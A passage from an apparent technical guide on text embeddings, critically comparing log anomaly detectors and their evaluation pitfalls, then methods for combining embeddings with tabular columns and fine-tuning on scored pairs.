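BGL and Thunderbird, another supercomputer log, have labels on individual messages. Researchers usually cut these logs into windows by time or by number of messages, and call a window anomalous if it contains at least one anomalous message. The window size can greatly change the task because it changes the share of windows that are anomalous. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) lists several versions of Spirit, a third supercomputer log. With one-hour windows, 81.7 per cent of the test windows are anomalous, so a detector that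 always raises the alarm has an F1 of 0.90. With 100-message windows, the share is 3.5 per cent and the same detector has an F1 of 0.07. In the Thunderbird version with 100-message windows, only 27 of 19,919 test windows are anomalous, so missing one lowers recall by almost four percentage points.

Overlap between windows also affects measured accuracy. Le and Zhang used windows of 20 messages that move forward one message at a time, so one anomalous message makes up to 20 windows anomalous, and recognising it can be counted as up to 20 correct detections. Splitting overlapping windows at random would also put nearly identical examples in both training and test data.

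A fault that takes longer to develop than one window is invisible to the detector, however good its vectors are.

### Combining the vectors in a window

The simplest way to get one vector for a window of log messages is to average the message vectors. Suppose "payment received" has the vector (1, 0) and "refund issued" has (0, 1). A payment followed by a refund averages to (0.5, 0.5), and so does a refund followed by a payment. Two payments and two refunds also average to (0.5, 0.5), so the average loses the number of messages as well as their order. A sum would keep the number, giving (1, 1) for one payment and one refund and (2, 2) for two of each.

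Averages also dilute rare events. If 99 messages have the vector (1, 0) and a single fault has (0, 1), the average is (0.99, 0.01). Its cosine similarity to a window without the fault is 0.99995. Scoring each message separately and keeping the highest score is often better.

An average of template vectors keeps more information when there are few templates. Xiao and colleagues counted 29 templates in HDFS and gave each a vector of 100 numbers. As long as no template's vector is a linear combination of the others, a linear head can recover each template's share of the session from the average. This isn't possible for BGL, where they found 2,746 templates.

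To use the order of log messages, a detector needs a sequence model, such as an LSTM (a network that processes one item after another) or a transformer that also receives each message's position. These models must be trained on the logs. Their input includes the order of the messages but not their times, so they treat a gap of a millisecond the same as a gap of an hour.

### Four detectors, two with language pre-training

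NeuralLog is the closest to the standard use of frozen embeddings. It passes each cleaned message through BERT, averages the token vectors of the last layer, adds position information, and feeds the sequence to a small transformer. Only this transformer is trained on the logs, using windows labelled as normal or anomalous.

BERT-Log (Chen and Liao, 2022) also starts from a pre-trained BERT but fine-tunes its weights. According to the survey *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025), BERT-Log reached an F1 of 0.99 on both HDFS and BGL, regardless of the amount of training data.

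*LogBERT* (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) uses BERT's architecture but not its pre-trained weights. It reduces each message to a template with Drain and gives each template a random starting vector, so the model never uses the templates' wording. It trains on about 5,000 normal sequences, learning to predict masked templates and to place normal sequences close to a common centre. To test a new sequence, LogBERT masks some of its templates and ranks the candidates for each gap. A template counts as anomalous if it is not among the top candidates, and LogBERT flags any sequence with too many anomalous templates. On HDFS, predicting masked templates accounted for most of the performance, with an F1 of 0.78 for that task alone, 0.05 for the common centre alone and 0.82 for both.

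ContraLog has no language pre-training either, but it does use the text of the messages. Dietz and colleagues train a tokeniser and a message encoder on each log from scratch. A second encoder takes the sequence of message vectors, with some masked, and predicts the masked ones. In the contrastive training, the other masked messages serve as non-matches. Each message then gets a context score, which is its distance from the prediction, and a point score, which is its distance from the nearest message in a sample of normal sequences.

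The table gives the published F1 scores.

| Detector | Language pre-training | Learns from | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLog | yes, frozen | labelled windows | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| BERT-Log | yes, fine-tuned | labelled windows | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| LogBERT | no | normal sequences | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| ContraLog | no | normal sequences | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two pre-trained detectors score higher on HDFS, but they were also trained on examples of the anomalies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. Le and Zhang split HDFS at random. For the other logs, they trained on the first 80 per cent and tested on the rest. In their experiment, plain logistic regression on template counts scored 0.96 on HDFS, close to NeuralLog's 0.98, but only 0.23 on BGL.

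Dietz and colleagues split all three logs by time, but they removed normal sequences from the test set until half of it was anomalous. This makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. ContraLog's precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.75 on HDFS imply false alarms on about 4.9 per cent of normal sessions. In the full dataset only 2.9 per cent of sessions are anomalous, which gives:

```
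true alarms     0.746 × 0.029 = 0.022
false alarms    0.049 × 0.971 = 0.047
precision       0.022 / (0.022 + 0.047) = 0.32
```

ContraLog's F1 on HDFS would then be 0.44 instead of 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.81 for BGL and 0.87 for Thunderbird. LogBERT raised fewer false alarms on HDFS in this experiment, so its F1 there would fall only from 0.78 to 0.68, and it would score higher than ContraLog. These figures are recalculated from the published precision and recall, and a stricter alarm threshold would help ContraLog.

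LogBERT's advantage on HDFS depends in turn on favourable conditions. In the main comparison, Dietz and colleagues fitted its parser on the whole dataset, including the test period, and let it skip short sequences. They then repeated the test under the conditions that ContraLog had faced:

| Detector and conditions | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogBERT, close to its original setup | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
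| LogBERT, same conditions as ContraLog | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| DeepLog, close to its original setup | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| DeepLog, same conditions as ContraLog | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

### Why the papers are hard to compare

The same dataset name can refer to different data in different papers. Le and Zhang's version of Thunderbird has 10 million messages, 4,934 of them anomalous. Guo and colleagues used the first 20 million messages, 758,562 of them anomalous, and Dietz and colleagues used all 211 million. The number of templates also varies between these papers, with 16, 29 or 46 for HDFS and 155, 334 or 2,746 for BGL.

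The review by Ma and colleagues helps explain how this came about. Anomaly detection and parsing together make up about two thirds of the work it covers. The anomaly detection papers come from software engineering, security, networking, data mining and AI, fields with different evaluation practices. Some systems take parsed templates as input, while others take raw text. Some also combine logs with other data, such as performance metrics, and Ma and colleagues had to exclude results where the logs' contribution could not be isolated.

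Most of the papers rely on a few large public logs. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) notes that these logs are often very uniform and usually have more than 10 million lines, whereas a company's log may be small and irregular.

### Easy anomalies and repeated sessions

Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023), in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, examined six public datasets and concluded that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events. Their code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, gives results for simple methods on HDFS, with 1 per cent of the normal sessions as training data:

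| Rule for raising an alarm | F1 |
|---|---|
| The session contains a template not in the training data | 0.53 |
| The session is unusually long or short | 0.54 |
| Either of the above | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar pairs of neighbouring templates | 0.85 |
| Unfamiliar triples of neighbouring templates | 0.88 |
| Template counts unlike those of any training session | 0.96 |

Counts beat even the two rules that use order. This is because HDFS normally stores each block on three machines, so a typical session contains three copies of most messages. The order in which the machines report is largely accidental, so a missing or extra copy is a better sign of trouble than an unusual order. A related program, *count vector clustering*, combines counts with an alarm for new templates and reaches a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.999. None of these methods uses the words in the messages or trains a neural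 network.

On BGL, a rule that flags every message with an unfamiliar template scores 0.993 on single lines. This score is less impressive than it looks because the repository draws its 43,992 training messages at random from the whole period, so they include normal templates from every part of the log. Le and Zhang found 842 BGL templates that appear only in the last fifth of the log. A rule trained only on earlier messages would flag all of these, including the harmless ones. *Try with Simpler* (2023) warns about this kind of leak, which hides the problem of unseen events.

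Xiao and colleagues measured how much the train-test split matters by changing only how they divided the data for six detectors. In HDFS, the 575,061 sessions have only 589 different sets of template counts, and after a random split, 99.95 per cent of the test sessions had the same counts as a training session. For a stricter test, they put all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split. For BGL, they trained on the first 70 per cent of the log and tested on the rest.

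Xiao and colleagues' "word vectors" come from Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. They trained it only on the log templates, so it has no outside knowledge of language. The table shows average precision, which summarises how near the top of a ranking the anomalies are. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of anomalies in the test set.

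| Detector | HDFS, random | HDFS, new count patterns | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Counts, boosted trees | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Template sequence, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Word vectors, logistic regression | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
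| Word vectors, boosted trees | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

With random splits, almost every detector looks close to perfect. The stricter splits lower all the scores and change the ranking. On HDFS, logistic regression on counts rises from fifth place to first. The HDFS scores under the stricter split vary a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.24), partly because a few very common patterns can fall on either side of the split. This split is also harsher than normal use, since most sessions in a running system repeat familiar patterns.

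BERT-Log's score of 0.99 on HDFS is no evidence that language pre-training helps, because boosted trees on template counts had an F1 of 0.998 there with a random split. On BGL, whether 0.99 is evidence of a benefit depends on the split. The same trees had an F1 of 0.989 with a random split but only 0.396 on the later period.

NeuralLog's score of 0.98 on BGL is harder to dismiss because Le and Zhang split that log by time. Overlapping windows may have raised the score, but the simple methods in the same experiment used the same windows and scored far lower.

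Deep models also take longer to train. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, training the LSTM on HDFS took 309 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for boosted trees on counts. They cite a 2024 comparison in which Yu and colleagues likewise found simple classical methods competitive once they accounted for the resources used in preprocessing and training.

### Where the words help

The best argument for embedding log messages is that a vector can represent a template that did not occur in training. BGL is a good dataset for testing this because its messages change a lot over time. In the later period that Xiao and colleagues used, 1,222 of the templates were new, and more than half of the anomalous windows contained at least one of them.

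With boosted trees, word vectors scored 0.676 there and counts scored 0.448. Word vectors also won in three of four shorter test periods, but lost in the earliest one, by 0.838 to 0.902. With logistic regression, they did worse than counts. They beat counts with all four parser settings, although average precision ranged from 0.617 to 0.741 across those settings. Word vectors therefore have an advantage, but it depends on the period, the classifier and the parser.

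Of the 1,222 new templates, 418 contained no word in the Word2vec model's vocabulary, so each became a vector of zeros. A text embedding model would give them usable vectors, because its tokeniser splits words outside its vocabulary, such as "datablockscanner", into pieces that are in it ("data", "block", "scan" and "ner").

Le and Zhang tested this more directly by changing the input to NeuralLog's classifier. The first two rows use Drain, and the last two use the cleaned messages.

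| Input for each message | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the template | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| BERT vector of the template | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Pre-trained word vectors | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| BERT vector of the message | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Replacing the template's number with a vector of its words nearly doubles the F1 on BGL but makes no difference on HDFS, which has few templates and hardly any new ones. Using whole messages brings a further gain, but part of it may come from the severity level and component name rather than from the message's meaning. NeuralLog's input includes both, while template-based detectors usually leave them out, and a word such as "error" is a strong hint of an anomaly.

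The experiment didn't include a copy of BERT with random weights, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from language training and how much from simply having the words as input. When Le and Zhang replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model with more pre-training, F1 fell on all four logs (to 0.88 on Thunderbird, for example), so better language training evidently doesn't guarantee better log vectors.

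*BGL log triage*, a small project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares a fine-tuned BERT with logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts. Both sort single BGL messages into four classes: normal, hardware, system configuration and application code. On templates that were not in the training data, BERT had an average F1 of 0.733 over the classes, and TF-IDF had 0.745. On all test messages, BERT had 0.829 and TF-IDF had 0.932. This is one person's experiment on one log, but it includes a baseline that has access to the same words as BERT, which most of the published work does not.

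Transfer from one system to another should be where word meaning helps most, because template numbers from one log mean nothing in another. Xiao and colleagues trained boosted trees on word vectors from one log and tested them on the other:

| Training → test | Word vectors from the training log only | Word vectors from both logs | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS → BGL | 0.191 | 0.325 | 0.101 |
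| BGL → HDFS | 0.089 | 0.142 | 0.029 |

The middle column also uses word weights from the test log, but not its labels. Both sets of results beat a random ranking, but neither is good enough to be useful. With the better vectors, an engineer who checked the top 5 per cent of BGL windows would find 16 per cent of the anomalies.

One cause is missing vocabulary. With vectors from HDFS alone, 92 per cent of BGL templates became zero vectors, which wouldn't happen with a pre-trained text model. A larger vocabulary can't fix the other problem, which is that each log has different kinds of anomalies. An anomaly in HDFS is often a missing or extra message, while in BGL it is usually one bad message.

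### Opposite outcomes

Shared words can also be a misleading sign of similar meaning. In the simplified model from the earlier sections, "payment failed" has a similarity of 0.5 to "payment succeeded" but 0 to "transaction declined". Language training should raise the second value, but it may also raise the first, because "failed" and "succeeded" occur in much the same contexts.

Training on context can give messages with different meanings similar vectors. Dietz and colleagues found that ContraLog's vectors for messages about a machine that "served block" overlapped with those for messages about an "exception while serving" one. They explain that the exception appears in place of the confirmation, so both occur in the same context. Messages about a process "terminating" and being "interrupted" also overlapped. This did little harm on HDFS because all of these messages also occur in normal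 sessions. In a system where the exception is the fault, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest normal message could miss it.

As with numbers, a trained classifier can separate similar messages more easily than a distance measure can. On BGL, which contains both "machine check enable" and "machine check interrupt", NeuralLog reached a recall of 0.98, so BERT's vectors probably keep such messages far enough apart for a classifier trained on labelled examples. LogAnomaly, an earlier detector that uses distances between templates, handles the problem with lists of synonyms and antonyms. Le and Zhang left it out of their comparison because operators have to add the terms of their own field by hand.

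The minimal-pair program from the section on numbers can test for this problem using two altered copies of each message, one reworded with the same outcome and one with only the outcome changed. If the copy with the changed outcome is often closer to the original than the reworded copy is, searches and alarms based on distance will not reliably separate successes from failures. The simplest remedy is to store the outcome in its own column, based on the severity level, a status code or a match against a short list of words such as "failed", "denied" and "timeout".

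### Faults in order, number and timing

Some faults produce only normal log messages. A refund may be logged before the payment, the third copy of a block may never arrive, or a backup may take five hours instead of one. These faults are in the order, number or timing of the messages, so better embeddings of individual messages can't reveal them.

ContraLog's scores show how little the supercomputer logs test such faults:

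| Scores in use | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only, average over messages | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Point only, average over messages | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Point only, highest message | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| All four scores | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On BGL and Thunderbird, it is enough to score each message by its distance to the nearest normal message and use the highest score in the sequence. Adding a sequence model does not improve detection. The highest score also works better than the average score, as the example with one fault among 100 messages would suggest.

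Detecting anomalies in HDFS logs requires context, but mostly just how many times each message occurs. Dietz and colleagues altered normal HDFS sessions and measured how the anomaly score changed. Moving a message by one position usually had little effect, though for some messages the score rose sharply. Removing or duplicating a single message usually raised the score a lot. Counting the messages that match each template would detect both removals and duplications with very little computation.

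None of these experiments tests timing. The sequence model can take the elapsed times described in the previous section as input alongside each message vector, or a separate rule can flag overdue messages.

Order matters much more in business-process logs, such as those of insurance claims, than in software logs. Business-process logs are already divided into cases and named activities, so they need no parser and no choice of window. Ma and colleagues exclude them from their review, and results on software logs only partly apply to them. A frozen text model gives each activity name one fixed vector. If the training data covers all the names, these vectors add little, because a sequence model can learn its own, as the network built by Evermann and colleagues did. Text vectors become useful when a company renames a step, or when someone applies the model to another company's claims. In those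 cases, the vectors for "claim approved" and "claim rejected" have to be far enough apart for the model to treat them differently.

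## Combining embeddings with the original columns of a table

Most tables mix columns that suit a text model with columns that don't. Take one row from a table of failed payments, where the task is to predict whether the customer will pay within a week:

```
amount   retries   plan    note
120.50   3         basic   Bank declined the card, customer will call back
```

With an embedding model that outputs 768 numbers, a prediction head can receive this row in three main ways. E(...) stands for the embedding:

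```
Embed the row, drop the columns (768 inputs)
    E("The amount is 120.50. The retries is 3. The plan is basic.
       The note is Bank declined the card, customer will call back.")

Embed the row, keep the columns (771 inputs)
    120.50, 3, basic, E(the same text)

Embed only the text column (771 inputs)
    120.50, 3, basic, E("Bank declined the card, customer will call back")
```

Keeping the original columns gives the head the exact amount. Without them, the head has to recover the amount from the vector, which often works badly for the reasons given in the section on numbers. Embedding the whole row lets the model use the other columns to interpret the note, but part of the vector then encodes those columns. Embedding only the text takes less compute when entries repeat, because the model runs only once per distinct entry.

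### One winner among 256 pipelines

Kolomenko and colleagues tested these options with 16 encoder-based models, along with a variant that combines the embedding of the whole row with only the numeric columns. They ran each of the four designs with and without compressing the vectors to 50 numbers, and with either logistic regression or boosted trees as the head, for a total of 256 pipelines. They used two datasets published in 2025 to avoid data that the models had seen in training. One has 4,900 usable records of lung patients, and the other has 9,537 network sessions, some of them attacks.

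Adding embeddings to the original columns usually worked better than replacing the columns with embeddings, and boosted trees usually worked better than logistic regression. But only one pipeline clearly beat boosted trees trained on the raw columns alone. The table compares that pipeline with the most similar ones, all of which use boosted trees as the final model.

| Input | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
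| Numeric columns + row embedding from bge-base | 0.77 |
| Raw columns only | 0.72 |
| Raw columns + encoding from random decision trees | 0.72 |
| Numeric columns + row embedding from e5-base | 0.71 |
| Numeric columns + row embedding from gte-base | 0.71 |
| Numeric columns + bge-base embedding of the other columns | 0.71 |

The best of 256 test scores is partly due to luck. The two test sets have about 980 and 1,907 rows, which gives the mean AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.01. If all the pipelines were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still score about 0.03 above the average. The actual lead of 0.05 is larger, so the choice of test rows probably doesn't explain all of it. However, two similar models in the same design show no gain, which is suspicious. Kolomenko and colleagues also used a single split of each dataset, and a mean gain of 0.05 could come from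 a gain of 0.10 on one dataset and none on the other. The result needs repeating on new splits before anyone builds on it.

Blayer, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *STRABLE*, derive a bound on how often two independent benchmarks pick different winners:

```
P(different winners) ≤ 2(k − 1) × Φ(−Δ√N / (σ√2))
```

Here k is the number of pipelines, N the number of datasets, Δ the best pipeline's true lead over the second best, σ the random variation of a pipeline's score between datasets, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 256 pipelines and two datasets, the bound falls below 5 per cent only if the lead is at least 3.7σ. With 108 datasets, a lead of 0.5σ is enough. The bound is loose, so smaller leads may be enough in practice, but two datasets are too few to identify the best pipeline.

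The same caution applies to choosing an embedding model. Kolomenko and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.08 between a model's performance and its score on the public MTEB leaderboard, compared with 0.56 for its number of parameters and −0.12 for its downloads. If each correlation rests on 16 models, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly −0.43 to 0.55 for leaderboard score and 0.09 to 0.83 for size. These overlap too much to establish that size is the better guide, and the winning model has only 109 million parameters. The list of models also gives GIST-large 109 million parameters and the ordinary GIST model 335 million, figures that appear to be swapped.

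Neither dataset contains free text. The text columns are disease type, treatment type, protocol, encryption and browser. A boosted-tree model can treat these as plain categories, so an embedding model's knowledge of language could add little.

### Gains over a weak baseline

Koloski, Margeloiu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Embeddings for Deep Learning on Tabular Data*, got better results by replacing every column with embeddings. They turned each cell into a sentence such as "The Age is 63", embedded each sentence separately with bge-base, and passed the vectors to a plain multilayer network (MLP), a ResNet or an FT-Transformer, which applies attention across columns. On seven small classification datasets, with ten random splits each, they compared each network with a version that learned its own encoding of the columns.

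The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, recalculated from the results for each dataset because most of the printed averages don't match those results.

| Head | Original columns | Embedded columns |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| MLP | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| FT-Transformer | 65.9 | 67.8 |
| XGBoost | 68.8 | – |
| Random forest | 69.5 | – |

All three networks improved, but tree-based models on the original columns won on six of the seven datasets.

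Some of the plain networks had also learned almost nothing. In the credit dataset, 70 per cent of customers belong to one class, and the plain MLP scored exactly 70.00 on all ten splits, the same as a program that always predicts that class. The plain FT-Transformer's scores on the hepatitis and blood-donation data, 78.72 and 76.00 with almost no variation, fit the same pattern. Part of the reported gain therefore comes from comparison with networks that had failed to train.

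Embeddings made all three networks worse on the blood-donation data. Koloski and colleagues suggest that this is because all its columns are numeric. But they also describe the heart, hepatitis and diabetes datasets as entirely numeric, and embeddings helped in eight of the nine comparisons on those three.

The head and the baseline thus explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Embeddings can help a network that makes poor use of raw columns, but they rarely improve on boosted trees that already use those columns well. The studies also differ in how they supply the embeddings, and neither tried both designs. An FT-Transformer that receives one vector per column can still distinguish the columns, whereas a single vector for the whole row merges them.

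### Larger tests of keeping the columns

More recent studies use many more tables and a different kind of head, a pre-trained tabular model such as TabPFN or TabICL. These models are transformers that have already been trained to make predictions on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. They take in the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, and output the predictions in one pass without training on that table.

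*Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (Schindler, Schambach and Höhne, 2026) tested inputs for TabICLv2 on 71 tables with informative text. Its method, CASE, starts from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained further on tables. Unlike a frozen general-purpose model, this model receives up to 128 training rows with their correct answers before it embeds a row, so the vector reflects the task.

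| Input to TabICLv2 | Accuracy (%) | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Columns, default handling | 75.9 | 56.4 |
| Columns + TF-IDF | 80.9 | 69.7 |
| Columns + MiniLM embeddings of text cells | 81.2 | 72.0 |
| CASE embedding only | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Columns + CASE | 82.5 | 73.9 |
| Columns + TF-IDF + CASE | 83.1 | 75.5 |

Keeping the columns improved both scores, though only slightly for classification. TF-IDF alone provided about 70 per cent of the total gain over the default. Comparing CASE only with the default would have credited the language model with most of the gain that simple word fragments can provide.

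Adding an embedding can make predictions worse. On TabArena, a benchmark of mostly numeric tables, adding CASE lowered TabICLv2's accuracy from 88.7 to 88.3 per cent and its R² from 79.9 to 78.5. Schindler and colleagues found the drop small but statistically significant. Inputs that add little information give a model more chances to fit accidental patterns.

Lefebvre, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TILE*, provide the strongest evidence for passing numbers to the head directly. TILE writes the whole row as text and runs it through a language model, but takes vectors only from the tokens of the text columns, averaging within each column. The head also receives the original numbers and categories. Removing the direct numbers cost between 11 and 16 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other change, even though the language model still read them. (On this scale, 0 and 100 are the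 worst and best scores among a fixed set of methods on each dataset.)

Dropping numeric columns probably does less harm in general than this loss suggests. TILE takes no vector from the number tokens, so without the direct columns a number can reach the head only through its influence on nearby text. CASE's vector covers the whole row, and dropping the columns did much less harm there. On the Stanford health records, too, a combination gave the best result, in this case a text embedding joined to a vector from a specialised model.

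### Which text columns gain from language knowledge

An encoder that compares spelling is an alternative to a language model. Cerda and Varoquaux (2019) propose two such encoders in *Encoding high-cardinality string categorical variables*, for columns with too many distinct values for one-hot encoding. Both work on substrings. "Police Officer II" and "Police Officer III" share most of their substrings, so they get similar vectors even though the encoders don't use the meaning of the words.

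In *Vectorizing string entries for data processing on tables*, Grinsztajn, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared more than 30 encoders on 14 prediction tasks to find out when substring encodings are enough. The diversity of a column's entries predicted this better than their length. They measured diversity by counting the different substrings of two to four characters in 1,000 rows. The count was 294 for a column of countries in a wine table, 932 for department names, 9,688 for song titles and 66,423 for book descriptions. Below about 3,000, language models added almost nothing over substrings, and above it they usually helped. Artist names are short but diverse, and replacing their substring encoding with an OpenAI embedding raised AUROC by 7.2 per cent.

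Outside knowledge is a plausible source of these gains. In a separate test, Grinsztajn and colleagues predicted the populations of European cities from the names of the city and country. They kept all the cities of a country on the same side of the split so that the head couldn't just learn which countries have large cities. Predictions from substrings were no better than chance, while predictions from OpenAI's embedding were still useful. The spelling of "Lyon" doesn't indicate the city's size, but the name appears many times in the web text used to train such models.

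The study may also explain the leaderboard result from Kolomenko and colleagues. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that models with higher MTEB scores did better on diverse columns, but not on columns with repetitive entries. Disease types and browser names are almost certainly repetitive, so one would expect a low correlation there. However, Grinsztajn and colleagues kept only the tasks where text improved the score by more than 3 per cent, half of those they found, so their results apply to tables already known to have useful text.

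STRABLE is a less narrowly selected set of 108 real tables, each with at least two text columns, on which Blayer and colleagues ran 445 pipelines. About half of the text columns are plain categories, 23 per cent are names, 17 per cent are structured codes and only 8 per cent are free text. The median entry has 17 characters. With every head, using text and numbers together beat using either alone, but encoding the text didn't require a large model. TF-IDF on short character sequences with TabPFN-2.5 gave one of the best combinations of accuracy and running time. Large language models became competitive on tables where free text was the most common type of text column, but only five tables were like this.

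How the researchers compressed the embeddings also affected the comparison. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance, and in the embeddings from LLaMA and Qwen, a few dimensions account for most of it. Rescaling every dimension before PCA improved those models' results, as expected from the section on collapse, but hardly changed the results of encoder-based models such as MiniLM. A benchmark that skips the rescaling can therefore underrate a large model.

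Mráz, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Foundation Models for Tabular Data With Text*, collected 13 tables with free-text columns such as notes, reviews or descriptions. They replaced only the text columns with vectors and kept the rest. Both XGBoost and TabPFNv2 did better on 12 of the 13 tables than they did without the text. The gains varied widely. TabPFNv2's R² rose from 0.001 to 0.237 for the prices of second-hand goods, but only from 0.679 to 0.692 for Airbnb prices. The scores with text are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of several encodings, and no encoding was best on every table.

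Mráz and colleagues also put the right answer in artificial text to test which encoders would preserve it. TF-IDF failed when the test rows used synonyms that were absent from the training rows. An average of fastText word vectors failed when random words surrounded the answer. A BERT-style model worked in both cases but failed when the text also contained words of the opposite sentiment. A note such as "refund refused, then approved after complaint" could cause the same problem in a real table.

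A text column can also be redundant. *MulTaBench* (Arazi, Shapira and colleagues, 2026) checked 56 datasets from existing benchmarks of tables with text. On about 23 per cent of them, combining the text with the other columns did not reliably beat using just one of the two.

### Pre-trained tabular models as a rival

One can choose a better head instead of a better embedding. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a tabular model that accepts up to a million rows and ranks first on TabArena and, with plain TF-IDF for the text, on STRABLE. These results come from the model's developer, and the STRABLE comparison includes only baselines published with the benchmark. Tuned neural networks still did better on larger tables and on tests with later time periods or unfamiliar groups, such as a new hospital. The weaker results on later time periods matter for logs and customer records, whose contents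 change over time.

In the tests of TILE by Lefebvre and colleagues, changing the text encoding made a large difference even with this model as the head. The table gives scores on the 100-point scale for 100 tables with 1,024 training rows each.

| Head | Text encoding | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | its own category handling | 52.2 | 40.8 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | TF-IDF | 76.2 | 76.1 |
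| TabPFN-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, each cell alone | 76.0 | 80.2 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | TILE with Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 89.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that is given one cell at a time is no better than TF-IDF for regression. A cell that says "E.T." could refer to a time zone, but in a row with "Spielberg" it refers to the film. When Lefebvre and colleagues prevented the language model from using other columns, TILE lost 7 to 10 points in regression and 3 to 7 in classification. In a separate test, replacing the column names with "Col 1", "Col 2" and so on lowered its scores by 2 to 3 points. TILE also takes its vectors from a middle layer of the language model, because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

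Whether a larger language model helped also depended on context. Embedding cells alone worked worse with Qwen3-8B than with Qwen3-0.6B. TILE's advantage over that method grew from 5.3 points with the smaller model to 17.8 with the larger one.

The 100-point scale magnifies some of these differences. In classification, TILE's best version led the strongest alternative by more than nine points on that scale, but their mean AUROCs were about 0.90 and 0.89. In regression, TILE's lead shrank from 14.3 points with 1,024 training rows to 7.0 with 50,000, though only seven datasets were that large. With enough examples, the head can learn from the table much of what the language model would have contributed. Lefebvre and colleagues chose TILE's settings on these 100 tables, but TILE also came first on STRABLE, which includes few of those tables.

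### A rule by column type

The right encoding depends more on the column than on the table. Dates and identifiers need the treatment described in the section on them. For the other types, the evidence supports these defaults:

| Column | Give the head | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The number itself, even if the text model also reads it | Removing direct numbers caused the largest loss in the tests by Lefebvre and colleagues |
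| Category with up to about 30 values | One-hot columns or the head's own category handling | Grinsztajn and colleagues found almost no gain from language models on repetitive columns |
| Names or codes with many values | TF-IDF on character sequences; add an embedding if the names are widely known | TF-IDF did well on STRABLE; embeddings helped with city populations |
| Free text | An embedding alongside TF-IDF | Text helped on 12 of 13 tables from Mráz and colleagues; Schindler and colleagues got their best scores from using both |

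Using PCA to reduce each text column's embeddings to about 30 numbers per row is a good default. On STRABLE, 60 or 120 numbers took longer and gave worse results. The limit of 30 comes from Blayer and colleagues, while TILE uses 50, so 30 is only a starting point.

In the payment table, the amount and the number of retries would stay as numbers, the plan would become a category, and only the note would need an embedding. The first comparison is between the columns alone and the columns plus TF-IDF features of the note. The second adds an embedding of the note to the columns and TF-IDF features. If the embedding helps, the next test gives the text model the whole row as input, while the head still receives the original columns. Each comparison should use several splits. The final choice should be based on validation data, and the test set should not be used until the end.

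## Adapting the model and relying on it in a deployed system

When a stock embedding model loses a number or a date, the simplest remedy is to give that field its own column. This doesn't help if the model goes wrong on the wording, for example by placing two descriptions of the same fault far apart. In that case the vectors themselves have to change, and there are three common ways to change them:

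| Approach | Data it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on pairs of records | Pairs with an agreed similarity score | The model fits the examples and fails on new templates |
| Continue training on the domain's text | A large amount of unlabelled text | Distances improve only a little |
| Train a small encoder from scratch | Very many records, plus labels for the final task | Days of training, and no outside knowledge of words |

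All of these require access to the model's weights, which many hosted services don't provide. According to Microsoft's page *text-embedding-ada-002*, for instance, customers of its cloud service can run that OpenAI model but cannot fine-tune it.

Continued training on domain text is rarely enough by itself. In Mikkelsen's tests on clinical documents, a BERT trained further on biomedical text retrieved far worse than a same-sized model trained contrastively on general text. Continued training makes more sense as a first stage before training on pairs, especially for logs full of words that were rare in the model's original training data.

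### Fine-tuning on scored pairs

Each training example consists of two texts, a and b, and a target score s. A common loss is the squared error:

```
loss = (cos(a, b) − s)²
```

If the pre-trained model gives two failures a similarity of 0.97 and an engineer scores them 0.3, the squared-error loss is (0.97 − 0.3)², or about 0.45, and training moves their vectors apart.

Merkel and Daley, in *Automating Build Failure Analysis Using Semantic Embeddings*, describe a system that analyzes failed software builds. They first tried structured data, which captured too little about each failure. Word counts worked in some cases, but they can't distinguish a client that failed to reach a server from a server that failed to reach a client. Merkel and Daley then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on scored pairs of text from projects in many programming languages. They wanted each vector to represent the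 action that failed and the fault that stopped it.

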